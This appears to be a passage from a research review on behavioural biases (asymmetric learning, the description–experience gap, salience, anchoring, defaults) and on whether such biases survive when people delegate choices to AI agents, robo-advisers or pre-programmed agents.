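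A newer experiment suggests that the effort of recall cannot be the whole cause. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, gave students in Osaka the exact formula, with all its numbers, and kept it on the screen. In one condition persistence was 0 and the average was 75, so the right forecast was 75 in every round and students had nothing to remember. Their forecasts still moved around, as if persistence were 0.64. When true persistence was 0.6, the implied figure was 0.76. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Duffy and colleagues compared each student's forecast for the next period with that student's forecast for the current one. A student who typed two similar numbers would therefore appear to believe in high persistence. Even so, a student who fully accepted the formula in the zero-persistence condition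 would have typed 75 each time. If the cause is a habit of seeing patterns in noise rather than limited memory, a large memory alone would not protect an agent from the bias.

### Good news and bad news

People may also learn at different speeds from pleasant and unpleasant surprises. In a standard model of learning by trial and error, a person holds an estimate V of what an option pays and adjusts it after each payment r:

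new V = V + α⁺ × (r − V) when r is higher than V

new V = V + α⁻ × (r − V) when r is lower than V

The two α values are learning rates. Suppose that an option pays $1 half the time and nothing otherwise, and that α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.1. From an estimate of $0.50, a win raises V to $0.65, but a loss lowers it only to $0.45. The estimate settles around the point where the average rise equals the average fall:

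0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.1 × V, so V = 0.75

This learner ends up valuing the option at about 75 cents, 50% above its true value, no matter how long it learns.

In 2017 Germain Lefebvre, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues reported that people choosing repeatedly between symbols with different chances of a reward learned faster from good surprises than from bad ones. In a companion study, participants also saw what the other symbol would have paid. For that symbol, they learned more from bad news. This looks more like a preference for evidence that they had chosen well than like optimism.

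The size of the asymmetry is uncertain, and so is its direction in some settings. People tend to repeat their last choice whatever the outcome, and this habit can look like fast learning from wins if a model doesn't account for it. Some experiments have found that people learn faster from losses. A related finding is that people revise their estimated risk of illness or accident more after good news than after bad, but critics have objected that the method could show an asymmetry even if responses were perfectly Bayesian. In a 2021 experiment where the news was only about money, Kai Barron found no asymmetry.

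The update rule needs only one stored number per option and does not depend on limits of attention or memory. The usual explanations for unequal learning rates in people are that they enjoy believing good things or like to have been right. Neither explanation obviously applies to software, but any program that learns from rewards could have unequal learning rates, by design or as a by-product of training.

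### Learning by sampling

Whether people read the odds or learn them from experience affects their choices, even when the options are the same. In the sampling design, participants see two buttons, each standing for an option they know nothing about. Each press shows one outcome, drawn at random from that option, and costs nothing. People press as often as they like, then make one choice that counts. A comparison group reads the outcomes and probabilities instead. The table gives the share of people who chose the risky option in a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues.

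| Risky option | Safe option | Chose risk after reading | Chose risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

In the first row, the rare event is the 20% chance of winning nothing. It put off most readers but few people who sampled. In every row, people who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less. Readers mostly chose as if it mattered more than its probability warranted, as prospect theory predicts. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

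Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience was 9.7 percentage points, or 13.4 on a measure based on prospect theory's predictions. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and about 7.5 when both were risky. A check for publication bias did not change the results.

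Much of the gap arises because people stop sampling early. When one option was safe, people pressed the two buttons a median of 14 times in total. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. In 36% of all trials where people decided when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome. When they had missed an outcome, their choices still made sense given what they had seen, as 89% favoured the option with the higher average in their own sample.

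It is unclear exactly how much of the gap comes from sampling error. In studies that reduced or removed the error, for example by making people draw 100 times, Wulff and colleagues still found an average gap of 14.8 points. Most of these studies included a safe option, so the fairer comparison is with the 20-point gap, which would mean sampling error accounts for only about a quarter of it. But individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and some methods removed only part of the error.

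Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated the possible causes in one experiment and found a larger role for sampling. The overall gap was 9.35 points, and the only cause with a significant effect on its own was that rare events appeared too rarely in people's samples. Once samples matched the true odds, people gave rare events too much weight whether they had read about them or drawn them. With 198 participants in five conditions, the experiment could easily have missed smaller causes. When participants saw accurate samples but had no record of them, the gap was about as large as the meta-analysis average, though not statistically significant. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed after they controlled for sampling. Small samples are therefore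 the best-supported cause, and researchers disagree about what remains of the gap once sampling is controlled for.

People sample little because it takes time and effort, and an agent that can easily draw 10,000 times will rarely miss a 10% outcome. But an agent that learns from a short record, such as one client's trades or three years of prices, can miss rare outcomes just as a person who sampled seven times can. The gap also affects how widely the findings on stated gambles apply. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that psychologists came to think poorly of human judgement partly because their experiments had stopped letting people learn by practice.

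### Features that stand out

Even with full information, people may not weigh all of it equally. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed salience theory to describe how a feature that stands out gets more weight than it deserves. They applied it first to gambles and then, in 2013, to products. A feature's salience depends on how far it is from the average of the options, in proportion to its size:

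salience = |a − average| ÷ (a + average)

The buyer gives full weight to whichever of price and quality is more salient, and multiplies the other by a number δ between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a shop sells two jackets. The plain one is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $40, and the better one is worth $125 and costs $60. The better one leaves the buyer $65 ahead and the plain one $60, so the better one is the right choice. At a ski resort, both jackets cost $50 more. The better one still costs $20 extra, so it should still win. Take a δ of 0.7:

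| | Price salience (plain, better) | Quality salience (plain, better) | Perceived value of plain | Perceived value of better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: $40 and $60 | 0.111, 0.091 | 0.059, 0.053 | 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30 | 0.7 × 125 − 60 = 27.5 |
| Resort: $90 and $110 | 0.053, 0.048 | 0.059, 0.053 | 100 − 0.7 × 90 = 37 | 125 − 0.7 × 110 = 48 |

In the shop, price stands out, so the buyer takes the plain jacket. At the resort, the same $20 difference looks small because prices are higher, so quality stands out and the buyer takes the better jacket.

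Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro found that when petrol prices rose in the United States, drivers switched from premium to regular far more than their lost income could explain. The theory's jacket calculation predicts the opposite. Bordalo and his co-authors account for the switch by adding remembered prices to the comparison, so that an unexpectedly high price stands out. This is plausible, since people do notice price rises, but the theory then predicts little until someone specifies what the buyer remembers. The theory also relies on limited attention, whereas a program that subtracts price from value for every jacket would buy the better one in both places.

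### Anchors, defaults and order

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a rigged wheel and then asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. A replication project published in 2014, with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, tested four anchoring questions and found effects of over one standard deviation on all of them, which is very large for psychology. But those questions gave people true bounds, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, so it was partly sensible to use the bounds in estimating.

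Results for prices have been less reliable. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those with the lowest. Later experiments mostly found weaker effects. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect in a large sample of people who priced a bottle of wine after seeing an obviously random number.

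One explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon because adjusting takes effort. Another is that the anchor brings matching facts to mind, so a high number makes people think of reasons for a high answer. Software may not have the first problem, but the second could affect any system whose answer depends on the associations its input triggers.

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 data sets by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues put the average effect at 0.68 standard deviations, though it varied widely between studies. In one American company, 86% of new employees joined the pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. The long-run effect on savings is much smaller. James Choi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automatic enrolment raises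 contributions by about 0.6% of income, after accounting for people who change jobs, withdraw money or would have joined later anyway.

Journals tend to publish successes, which may inflate the average effects reported for nudges. In a 2022 meta-analysis of all kinds of nudges, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, it was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Even with an average near zero, nudges could have large effects in some settings, and the pension result is too large to dismiss.

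People may keep a default because switching takes effort, because they take the default as a recommendation, or because it becomes the reference point from which they count losses. Only the first explanation depends on limited effort. An agent could reasonably treat a default as advice from someone who knows more, but experiments on agents are needed to show whether they do.

Order affects even expert readers. The US National Bureau of Economic Research used to email economists a weekly list of new papers in an order unrelated to quality. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues found that the paper at the top got about 30% more views, downloads and citations than the others. Raluca Ursu studied hotel searches for which the travel site Expedia had shuffled the results. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. This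 suggests that order mattered because looking further down the list takes effort, not because people thought better of the hotels at the top.

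## Theory: how a bias could enter or leave a delegated choice

A person looking for a hotel reads only as far down the list as their patience allows. If an agent does the search, the choice depends instead on the person's instructions, the record of their past choices, the model's training, how sellers present the options, and what the person still decides. A bias can enter through any of these.

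### Five routes into the choice

People may already be biased when they write an agent's instructions. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses this as an example of a choice that depends on something irrelevant to the person's interests. An agent taking the order would receive a different instruction in the late afternoon than after lunch, and would carry out either. Better models may not help much. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish preferences that people fail to express from preferences that the agent misunderstands, and they expect only the misunderstandings to shrink as models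 improve.

An agent that works from past choices can copy habits its principal dislikes. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that orders food based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger and larger ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also cite a 2022 audit of Facebook, whose feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The feed ranked posts lower when the friend was of a different race in the United States or a different religion in India, even after the auditors accounted for the user's interest in the content. Users valued both groups' posts equally when the auditors asked them directly. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show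 the pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the feed had learned a bias from quick, automatic clicks.

Training can give a model the biases of people other than its principal. Developers usually use radiologists' diagnoses to train software that reads X-rays, because they rarely have a record of what was wrong with the patient. The software so learns to predict what a radiologist would write, including when the radiologist ignores how rare a disease is or expects a positive result after a run of negative ones. Language models similarly learn from text people wrote.

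Developers also adjust language models using people's ratings of the models' answers. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) argues that this can reward advice for seeming helpful at the time rather than for turning out well. A model that advises on two similar products might then emphasize whatever is surprisingly good or bad about one of them. In the paper's numerical example, all of the advice is accurate, but a perfectly rational user gains nothing from it.

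Sellers and platforms decide the product order, the default and the wording. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents choose a product in 1,000 trials for each product type, shuffling the positions on the page each time. An agent that buys a product more often in one position than in another is responding to the position itself. This bias comes from the model, though sellers can exploit it, and it can affect a principal who would have read the whole page.

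People also decide whether to use an agent and whether to approve what it proposes. In a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company, reported by The Conversation (2026), most consumers said they would not want an agent to complete a purchase alone. Their caution may be sensible, but people also turn down help for worse reasons. In a travel-booking study described by Providence Business News, people who learned that their choices were predictable deliberately chose trips that conflicted with their own stated preferences. An investor who hates to sell at a loss might hand an agent only the shares that have gained value. The agent's trading record would then look unbiased even though the investor still held every losing share.

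### What each explanation of a bias predicts

Whether a bias should survive delegation depends on its cause. For example, a person with a λ of 2.25 refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, while a person without loss aversion accepts it. The table shows what a capable agent given no explicit rule should do for each person under three explanations of the refusal.

| Why people refuse | Agent of a loss-averse client | Agent of a client without loss aversion |
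|---|---|---|
| Weighing up a gamble takes effort | Accepts | Accepts |
| They have a taste for avoiding losses, which the agent has learned | Refuses | Accepts |
| The cause is unknown, but the model copies the pattern from human text | Refuses | Refuses |

If the bias comes from the effort of deciding, an agent that can only estimate the odds roughly or has limited time can still show it. The bias should then shrink as the model becomes more capable or gets more time. If loss aversion is instead a preference, a more capable agent should learn its client's degree of loss aversion (λ) more accurately, so agents acting for different people should make different choices.

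If the model learned the pattern from human text, it may refuse the gamble for both clients and when it acts for nobody. Further training could strengthen or weaken the bias. A model that predicts human writing better may reproduce human errors more closely, but that writing also includes textbooks that explain the errors. A model might therefore answer Allais's problem correctly in its familiar form but make the usual mistake when the same odds appear in a choice between insurance policies.

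An agent may accept the gamble because it has done a calculation that people find hard, or because it doesn't account for a preference that they really have. Its acceptance therefore doesn't prove that people are wrong to refuse.

### A model of biased shoppers and unbiased AI

In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) work out what happens when shoppers have the bias that salience theory describes, the AI has no bias, and sellers adjust their prices.

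Three sellers offer products A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A shopping platform hosts two of them, and the third is on sale elsewhere. Shoppers differ in θ (theta), the amount they would pay for one more unit of quality, which varies evenly between 0 and a maximum, Θ. A shopper's true gain from a product of quality q at price p is:

u = θ × q − p

Without AI, shoppers compare only the two hosted products. As with the jackets, they give full weight to whichever stands out, price or quality, and multiply the other by δ. A stronger bias means a lower δ. Once sellers have settled on their prices, price always stands out. If quality stood out, the better product would also be cheaper per unit of quality, and nobody would buy the other one. Its seller would then have to change its price. Shoppers therefore act as if their gain were δ × θ × q − p.

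The AI has access to all three products and knows every shopper's θ. Under assistance, it ranks the products by true gain and recommends the top two, which the shopper compares using the same distorted weights. Under delegation, it selects the top product, and the shopper buys it unless the true gain is negative. Sellers know which arrangement applies and have no production costs. Each seller charges all shoppers the same price.

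When the platform hosts A and C and there is no AI, their prices are:

p(A) = 2δΘ × q(A) × (q(A) − q(C)) ÷ (4q(A) − q(C))

p(C) = δΘ × q(C) × (q(A) − q(C)) ÷ (4q(A) − q(C))

Both prices are proportional to δ. Without AI, a stronger bias makes A's extra quality seem less valuable, so the sellers compete harder on price. Every shopper still buys the same product but pays less for it.

Suppose that Θ is $10, δ is 0.7, and the qualities of A, B and C are 20, 11 and 10. The formulas for the three arrangements give these prices:

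| Product | Quality | No AI | Assistance | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $40.00 | $32.52 | $46.46 |
| B | 11 | Not shown | $2.04 | $2.92 |
| C | 10 | $10.00 | $0.93 | $1.33 |

B and C become very cheap when they compete directly, because they are nearly identical and cost nothing to make. Suppose a shopper would pay $4.50 per unit of quality. When price stands out, a unit seems worth only 0.7 × $4.50 = $3.15 to that shopper.

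| Arrangement | Products compared | Perceived gain | Purchase | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | A and C | $23.00 and $21.50 | A | $50.00 |
| Assistance | A and B | $30.48 and $32.61 | B | $47.46 |
| Delegation | None | – | B | $46.58 |

The assistant ranked the products correctly. A was still the best option, with a true gain of $57.48, and its price had fallen by more than $7. But the shopper now compared A with B instead of C. Compared with C, each extra unit of quality in A had cost $3.00, less than the $3.15 it seemed to be worth. Compared with B, it cost $3.39, so the shopper switched to B and ended up $2.54 worse off than without AI. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. With these numbers, only about 5.5% of shoppers are worse off, and the average gain rises from $64 to $72.

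Delegation removes the distorted comparison, and at the prices from the assistant case the agent would have bought A. But sellers know that agents give quality its full weight, so A's seller raises the price to $46.46. Each extra unit of quality in A now costs $4.84, which is more than it is worth to this shopper, so the agent correctly buys B. The 57% of shoppers in this example who used to buy A are all worse off than without AI. The other shoppers benefit enough to keep the average gain at about $64. In general, when the platform hosts A and C, delegation raises the average gain only if B is good enough.

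Assistance can even raise prices if the platform hosts A and B. Some shoppers see B next to A, while others see it next to C. Because B's seller charges everyone the same, cutting the price to win shoppers from C also means earning less from those comparing B with A. The seller may prefer to give up on the shoppers who see C and keep the price high, which lets A's seller charge more too. The average shopper can gain or lose.

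These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the assistant does not anticipate how its shortlist will affect the shopper. If it had shown this shopper only A, it would have avoided the loss, at least until sellers changed their prices. For delegation, the most important assumption is that the AI knows θ. An AI that estimated θ from the shopper's earlier purchases, without allowing for salience, could arrive at $3.15 instead of $4.50. At the assistant's prices it would then buy B, as the shopper did, and the bias would persist under delegation.

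### What a faithful agent owes a biased principal

In the model, $4.50 is the right figure by definition, but with real people, someone has to decide whether an agent should follow their choices or a corrected version of those choices.

The case for correcting biases is that people who use an agent to get better decisions gain nothing if it repeats their mistakes. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, all the facts, unlimited mental capacity and perfect self-control. On this view, an agent should choose what its principal would have chosen under those conditions. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification", a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They criticize it but accept it in simple cases. Energy suppliers in some markets sell exactly the same product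 at different tariffs. Many households fail to pick the cheapest, and it's hard to see why anyone would want an agent to copy that mistake.

The case for copying is that choices are the best evidence of what people want, and that an agent that overrides them is acting as a guardian. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops a way to judge welfare by choices alone. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", such as a default or an anchor, which can affect a choice but should not count when judging it. One option is better than another if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person's choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other. This rule never ranks options in a circle, and it overrules a choice only if there is a separate reason to disregard the situation in which the person made it.

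Correction may also encourage people to misstate what they want. In a model by Immorlica and colleagues, a user describes their preferences to an AI, which also applies a penalty set by its designer. A user who knows the penalty can exaggerate to cancel it out. Similarly, a client whose agent discounted what they said about losses might claim to hate losses more than they do. Exaggeration can backfire when users don't know which options are available.

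A correcting agent must also work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake, and choices alone do not reveal this. The client who keeps the $80 share may hate to sell at a loss, or may think the chance of trouble is 30%. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes inferring someone's goals from their behaviour as underspecified, meaning many answers fit the same evidence. *MindZero* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to infer people's beliefs and goals from their actions, but the full calculation can be impossible because there are infinitely many possibilities.

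Kleinberg and colleagues argue that more data will not solve this problem, because better predictions of what people do don't reveal what they want. An agent also needs a psychological theory that links the two, much as sonar needs physics to turn echoes into distances. Asking people how satisfied they are is not a simple solution either. Infante and colleagues note that the answers depend on what people happen to be thinking about.

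Loss aversion is hard to correct. In one experiment, students who had received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. Infante and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. They argue that anyone who picks a "true" figure is imagining a perfectly rational person inside the real one, without a psychological account of how that inner person thinks.

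A defender of correction can reply that no inner person is necessary, because anyone who notices a conflict between their own answers has a reason to change one of them. That seems right, but it doesn't give the agent a price. Bernheim and Rangel's rule at least gives a range. Under it, an agent acting for someone who held both valuations should sell the mug for $8 and refuse $2. At $5 the person's choices conflict, so the rule gives the agent no guidance.

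Bernheim and Rangel also distinguish between conditions of experience and conditions of choice. Delegation changes the conditions of choice, because someone else is choosing, but not how a person experiences the outcome. If the client with the $80 share is upset whenever the account shows a realised loss, a sale by an agent will still upset them, and a faithful agent should take that distress into account. If the client only dreads making the sale, delegation removes the distress, and the agent can sell.

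A standing order never to sell at a loss may not settle what an agent should do for the person who gave it. Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice about how to choose as just another choice, and they see no compelling reason to rank it above what the person would choose on the day.

The case for correction is much stronger when the client misjudges a probability, as when base-rate neglect leads the client to sell the share for too little. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices made by people who misunderstand their options, such as American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. As evidence of such a mistake, they suggest the person's own admission or a simple test of what the person knows. An agent could run that test by asking the client how likely trouble is. But if the agent had learned from people who neglect base rates, it might replace one mistake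 with another.

Probability weighting is harder to classify, because a person can know that the chance of winning is 1% and still treat it as 6%. If this happens because gambles are difficult to value, as Enke and Graeber's results suggest, the agent should use 1%. But if the person enjoys the hope a lottery ticket gives them, that hope is part of what they are buying, and a faithful agent should buy the ticket.

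In Allais's problem, the person knows all the odds and still gives two answers that together violate expected utility theory. Infante and colleagues point out that the theory does not specify which answer should change. An agent that always maximised expected utility would have to overrule one answer without knowing which the person would rather keep. It could explain the conflict and ask, but the person's reply might depend on how the agent worded the question.

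## Earlier evidence from human proxies and rule-based software

Fund managers invest their clients' savings, and for about a decade simple programs have picked portfolios for small investors. Researchers have compared both arrangements with people choosing for themselves. This provides some evidence of how delegation affects biases when no language model is involved.

### Choosing for another person

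If loss aversion comes from the dread of losing one's own money, it should weaken when the money belongs to someone else. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) tested this with real money on a large random sample of the Danish population. People choosing for others took the same risks as people choosing for themselves when no gamble could produce a loss, but took more risk when losses were possible. General risk aversion would have affected both kinds of gamble, so Andersson and colleagues attributed the difference to loss aversion, which they interpreted as an emotional bias that fades when someone else will bear the loss.

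That explanation depends on a particular formula, in which utility has a kink at zero. Füllbrunn and Luhan (2017), in *Decision making for others: The case of Loss Aversion*, point out that tests on the Danish data without such a formula showed no significant difference in loss aversion. Ferdinand Vieider and colleagues reported in 2016 that they could reproduce the effect with the Danish team's formula but not with others.

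Füllbrunn and Luhan therefore measured loss aversion more directly. At a Dutch and a German laboratory, they offered 142 people six gambles, each with an even chance of winning €6 or losing a fixed sum between €2 and €7. One group chose for themselves, another chose for a stranger and had nothing at stake, and a third made choices that applied equally to themselves and a stranger. If each euro counts equally, λ is €6 divided by the largest loss a person will accept. The table covers the 125 people who gave consistent answers.

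| Who won or lost the money | People | Largest loss the median person accepted | Median λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser | 47 | €4 | 1.50 |
| The chooser and a stranger | 43 | €4 | 1.50 |
| A stranger only | 35 | €5 | 1.20 |

Füllbrunn and Luhan conclude that loss aversion falls only when the chooser has no stake. If so, a fund manager with savings in the same fund would be as loss-averse as the clients. The medians overstate the contrast, though. On average, people who shared the result refused more gambles than those choosing only for a stranger and fewer than those choosing only for themselves, falling almost exactly halfway between. The groups were too small to distinguish half an effect from none.

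In eight studies reported in *Self–other decision making and loss aversion*, Polman (2012) found that people were less loss averse when choosing for others than for themselves. The studies covered gambles, choices without risk, and social matters such as status. Fenja Ziegler and Richard Tunney found in 2015 that framing effects were also weaker when people chose for someone else.

For risk in general, the direction is much less clear. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between choices for oneself and for others. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) reviewed conflicting studies, some of which had found a strong shift towards risk while others had found no shift or a shift away from it. Across studies, any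 average difference is very small. Loss aversion could still be lower when people choose for others, because that would affect only choices that involve losses. The averages also combine settings with opposite effects. In medical decisions, for example, people accept less risk for others than for themselves.

One explanation is that people choose for others whatever is socially approved of in that situation. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, note that earlier studies found riskier choices for others where people admire risk-taking, and they expected less risky choices where physical safety is at stake. Another explanation is fear of blame, which *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* predicts will make people especially keen to lock in sure gains and avoid sure losses when choosing for others. This would strengthen the usual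 switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses, but Ziegler and Tunney found that the switch was weaker when people chose for others.

Accountability probably explains some of the conflict. In several experiments, people took less risk for others when they felt responsible for the result or knew they would have to answer for it. The anonymous strangers in the Dutch and German laboratories could not complain to anyone. But a broker who has to explain a realised loss to a client might hold on to the $80 share to avoid that conversation, even without caring what the client paid.

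### An automated investment adviser

Professional advisers may also have biases. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) cite research suggesting that advisers pass these on to clients, and add that an adviser who recognises a client's mistake may still cater to it. The paper examines a program that in principle avoids both problems.

An Indian broker introduced the program in July 2015 and offered it to clients for free. It loads the client's shares and works out the mix with the best expected return for its volatility, using a method the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The calculation uses three years of daily prices and doesn't use the price the client paid. The program can also suggest up to 15 heavily traded shares that the client doesn't own. A client who agrees can place all the orders with one click. The program assists clients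 but doesn't take over their decisions, and they can still make other trades.

D'Acunto and colleagues had the broker's trading records from April 2015 to January 2017. They compared each client's trades before and after the client first used the program, which rules out fixed traits such as sex or general ability as explanations. Besides the disposition effect, they measured trend chasing (buying shares that have just risen) and the rank effect (selling the best and worst performers in a portfolio while ignoring those in the middle).

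| Bias | Measure | Before | Change after first use | Change relative to clients who missed a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect | Share of gains sold minus share of losses sold | About 2 points | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Trend chasing | Days on which the price rose, out of the five before a purchase | 2.45 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Rank effect, best performers | Extra tendency to sell them, compared with middling shares | About 22% | −5.7 points | −5.8 points |
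| Rank effect, worst performers | The same for the worst | Close to zero | No clear change | No clear change |

The disposition effect fell by about 30% and the preference for selling the best performers by about 26%. The two declines overlap, because the best performer in a portfolio is usually a share that has gained. The result for trend chasing is not very informative, because clients on average had no such bias to reduce. Before they used the program, they bought shares that had risen on slightly fewer than half of the previous five days.

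The last column shows a check on whether something else, such as a new interest in investing, led clients both to try the program and to trade differently. On some days the broker had its human advisers phone clients to promote the program. D'Acunto and colleagues compared clients who answered and used the program during the call with clients whom advisers tried to reach on the same day but who didn't answer. The fall in the disposition effect was slightly larger in this comparison.

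Whether a client missed the call was close to chance, but clients who answered chose whether to use the program. The comparison leaves out those who declined, and those who accepted may have been readier to change their habits anyway. The adviser's encouragement might also have had its own effect. D'Acunto and colleagues reply that advisers regularly phoned these clients with other suggestions, so one more conversation should not have changed much.

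It is also unclear whether the clients' own behaviour changed. If a client accepts ten trades from a program that ignores purchase prices and then makes ten more in the old way, the client's record will look less biased even though the client has learned nothing. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be mechanical in this way, and that their data cover too short a period to test for learning. The typical client used the program only once. The source of the improvement may not matter to someone who wants better results, but a mechanical improvement would last only as long as the client kept accepting the program's trades.

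Among clients who showed the disposition effect beforehand, almost 85% of the most biased quarter improved, compared with about 60% of the least biased quarter. Some of this difference would arise by chance, since people who look extreme in one period tend to look more ordinary in the next.

The financial benefits went mainly to clients who had held few shares. Those with one or two roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved compared with the market. Clients with more than ten paid more in trading fees and earned no better returns. The missed-call comparison confirmed that clients with few shares bought more of them, but not that volatility fell. So a weaker bias did not guarantee a better outcome. The people who took up the advice were also not those who needed it most. Before any allowance for the program's effects, users had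 about two and a half times as much invested as other clients, and the shares they bought did less badly.

D'Acunto and colleagues don't report how often clients rejected the proposed trades. A client who hates to sell at a loss could ignore the proposal, or could buy the losing share back the next day. Taking away that control might not help, because people are more willing to rely on an imperfect program if they can adjust what it does. The broker's design kept clients in control, which may have led more of them to use the program but left part of the disposition effect in place.

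The program may also have had a bias of its own. D'Acunto and colleagues think it probably gave too much weight to shares that had already risen a lot, because it judged them on only three years of prices. That would be a form of trend chasing, over years rather than days, and it would have affected every client who accepted the advice. A fixed rule can thus be biased without any human weakness causing it, though in this case anyone who reads the method can find the cause.

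### Instructions written in advance

In another group of experiments, people set the rules for a simple agent before a game began and could not step in afterwards. Most of these experiments concern fairness and cooperation rather than risk. They are relevant to whether agents inherit human biases because they show that people may tell an agent to choose differently than they would themselves during the game.

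de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both with nothing. People offered more when they acted through an agent than when they played directly. As responders, they were also more likely to reject unfair offers. In a longer negotiation against a counterpart who kept making unfair offers, people who had programmed an agent were less likely to reach a deal.

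de Melo and colleagues describe all this as fairer behaviour, but fairer does not mean less biased. A responder who turns down a fifth of the money gives up a certain gain, so anyone who cared only about money would do better to accept. By that standard, programming an agent moved responders further from the benchmark. By a standard that includes a dislike of unfairness, it may have moved them closer.

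In one experiment, participants had no agent but considered the possible offers and stated their decisions beforehand. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who had programmed an agent. The change therefore seems to come from deciding in advance, when a person has to find a rule that suits every case. Researchers who compare delegated choices with choices made in person may wrongly attribute this change to the software unless they include a third group that decides in advance without an agent.

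A later study by the same researchers found a similar result with self-driving cars. Its 1,225 volunteers programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they would have when driving, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The paper itself, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), attributes this to short-term selfish rewards standing out less to someone writing a program.

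The collective-risk game adds a shared danger. In the version used in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 to a common fund. If they fall short, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever they kept. Reaching the target is well worth it, because a player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20, while a player in a group where nobody contributes keeps 4 on average. Eight of 12 groups playing for themselves reached the target, as did 13 of 15 groups that picked ready-made agents and 7 of 8 that customised their own. Even with both kinds of agent counted together, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

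*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with less encouraging results. In it, 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4 each round, 91% of the groups playing without agents reached the target, but only about half of the groups using agents did. The groups using agents paid in about as much on average, but some overshot and others fell just short because nobody could adjust an agent's contributions in the last rounds.

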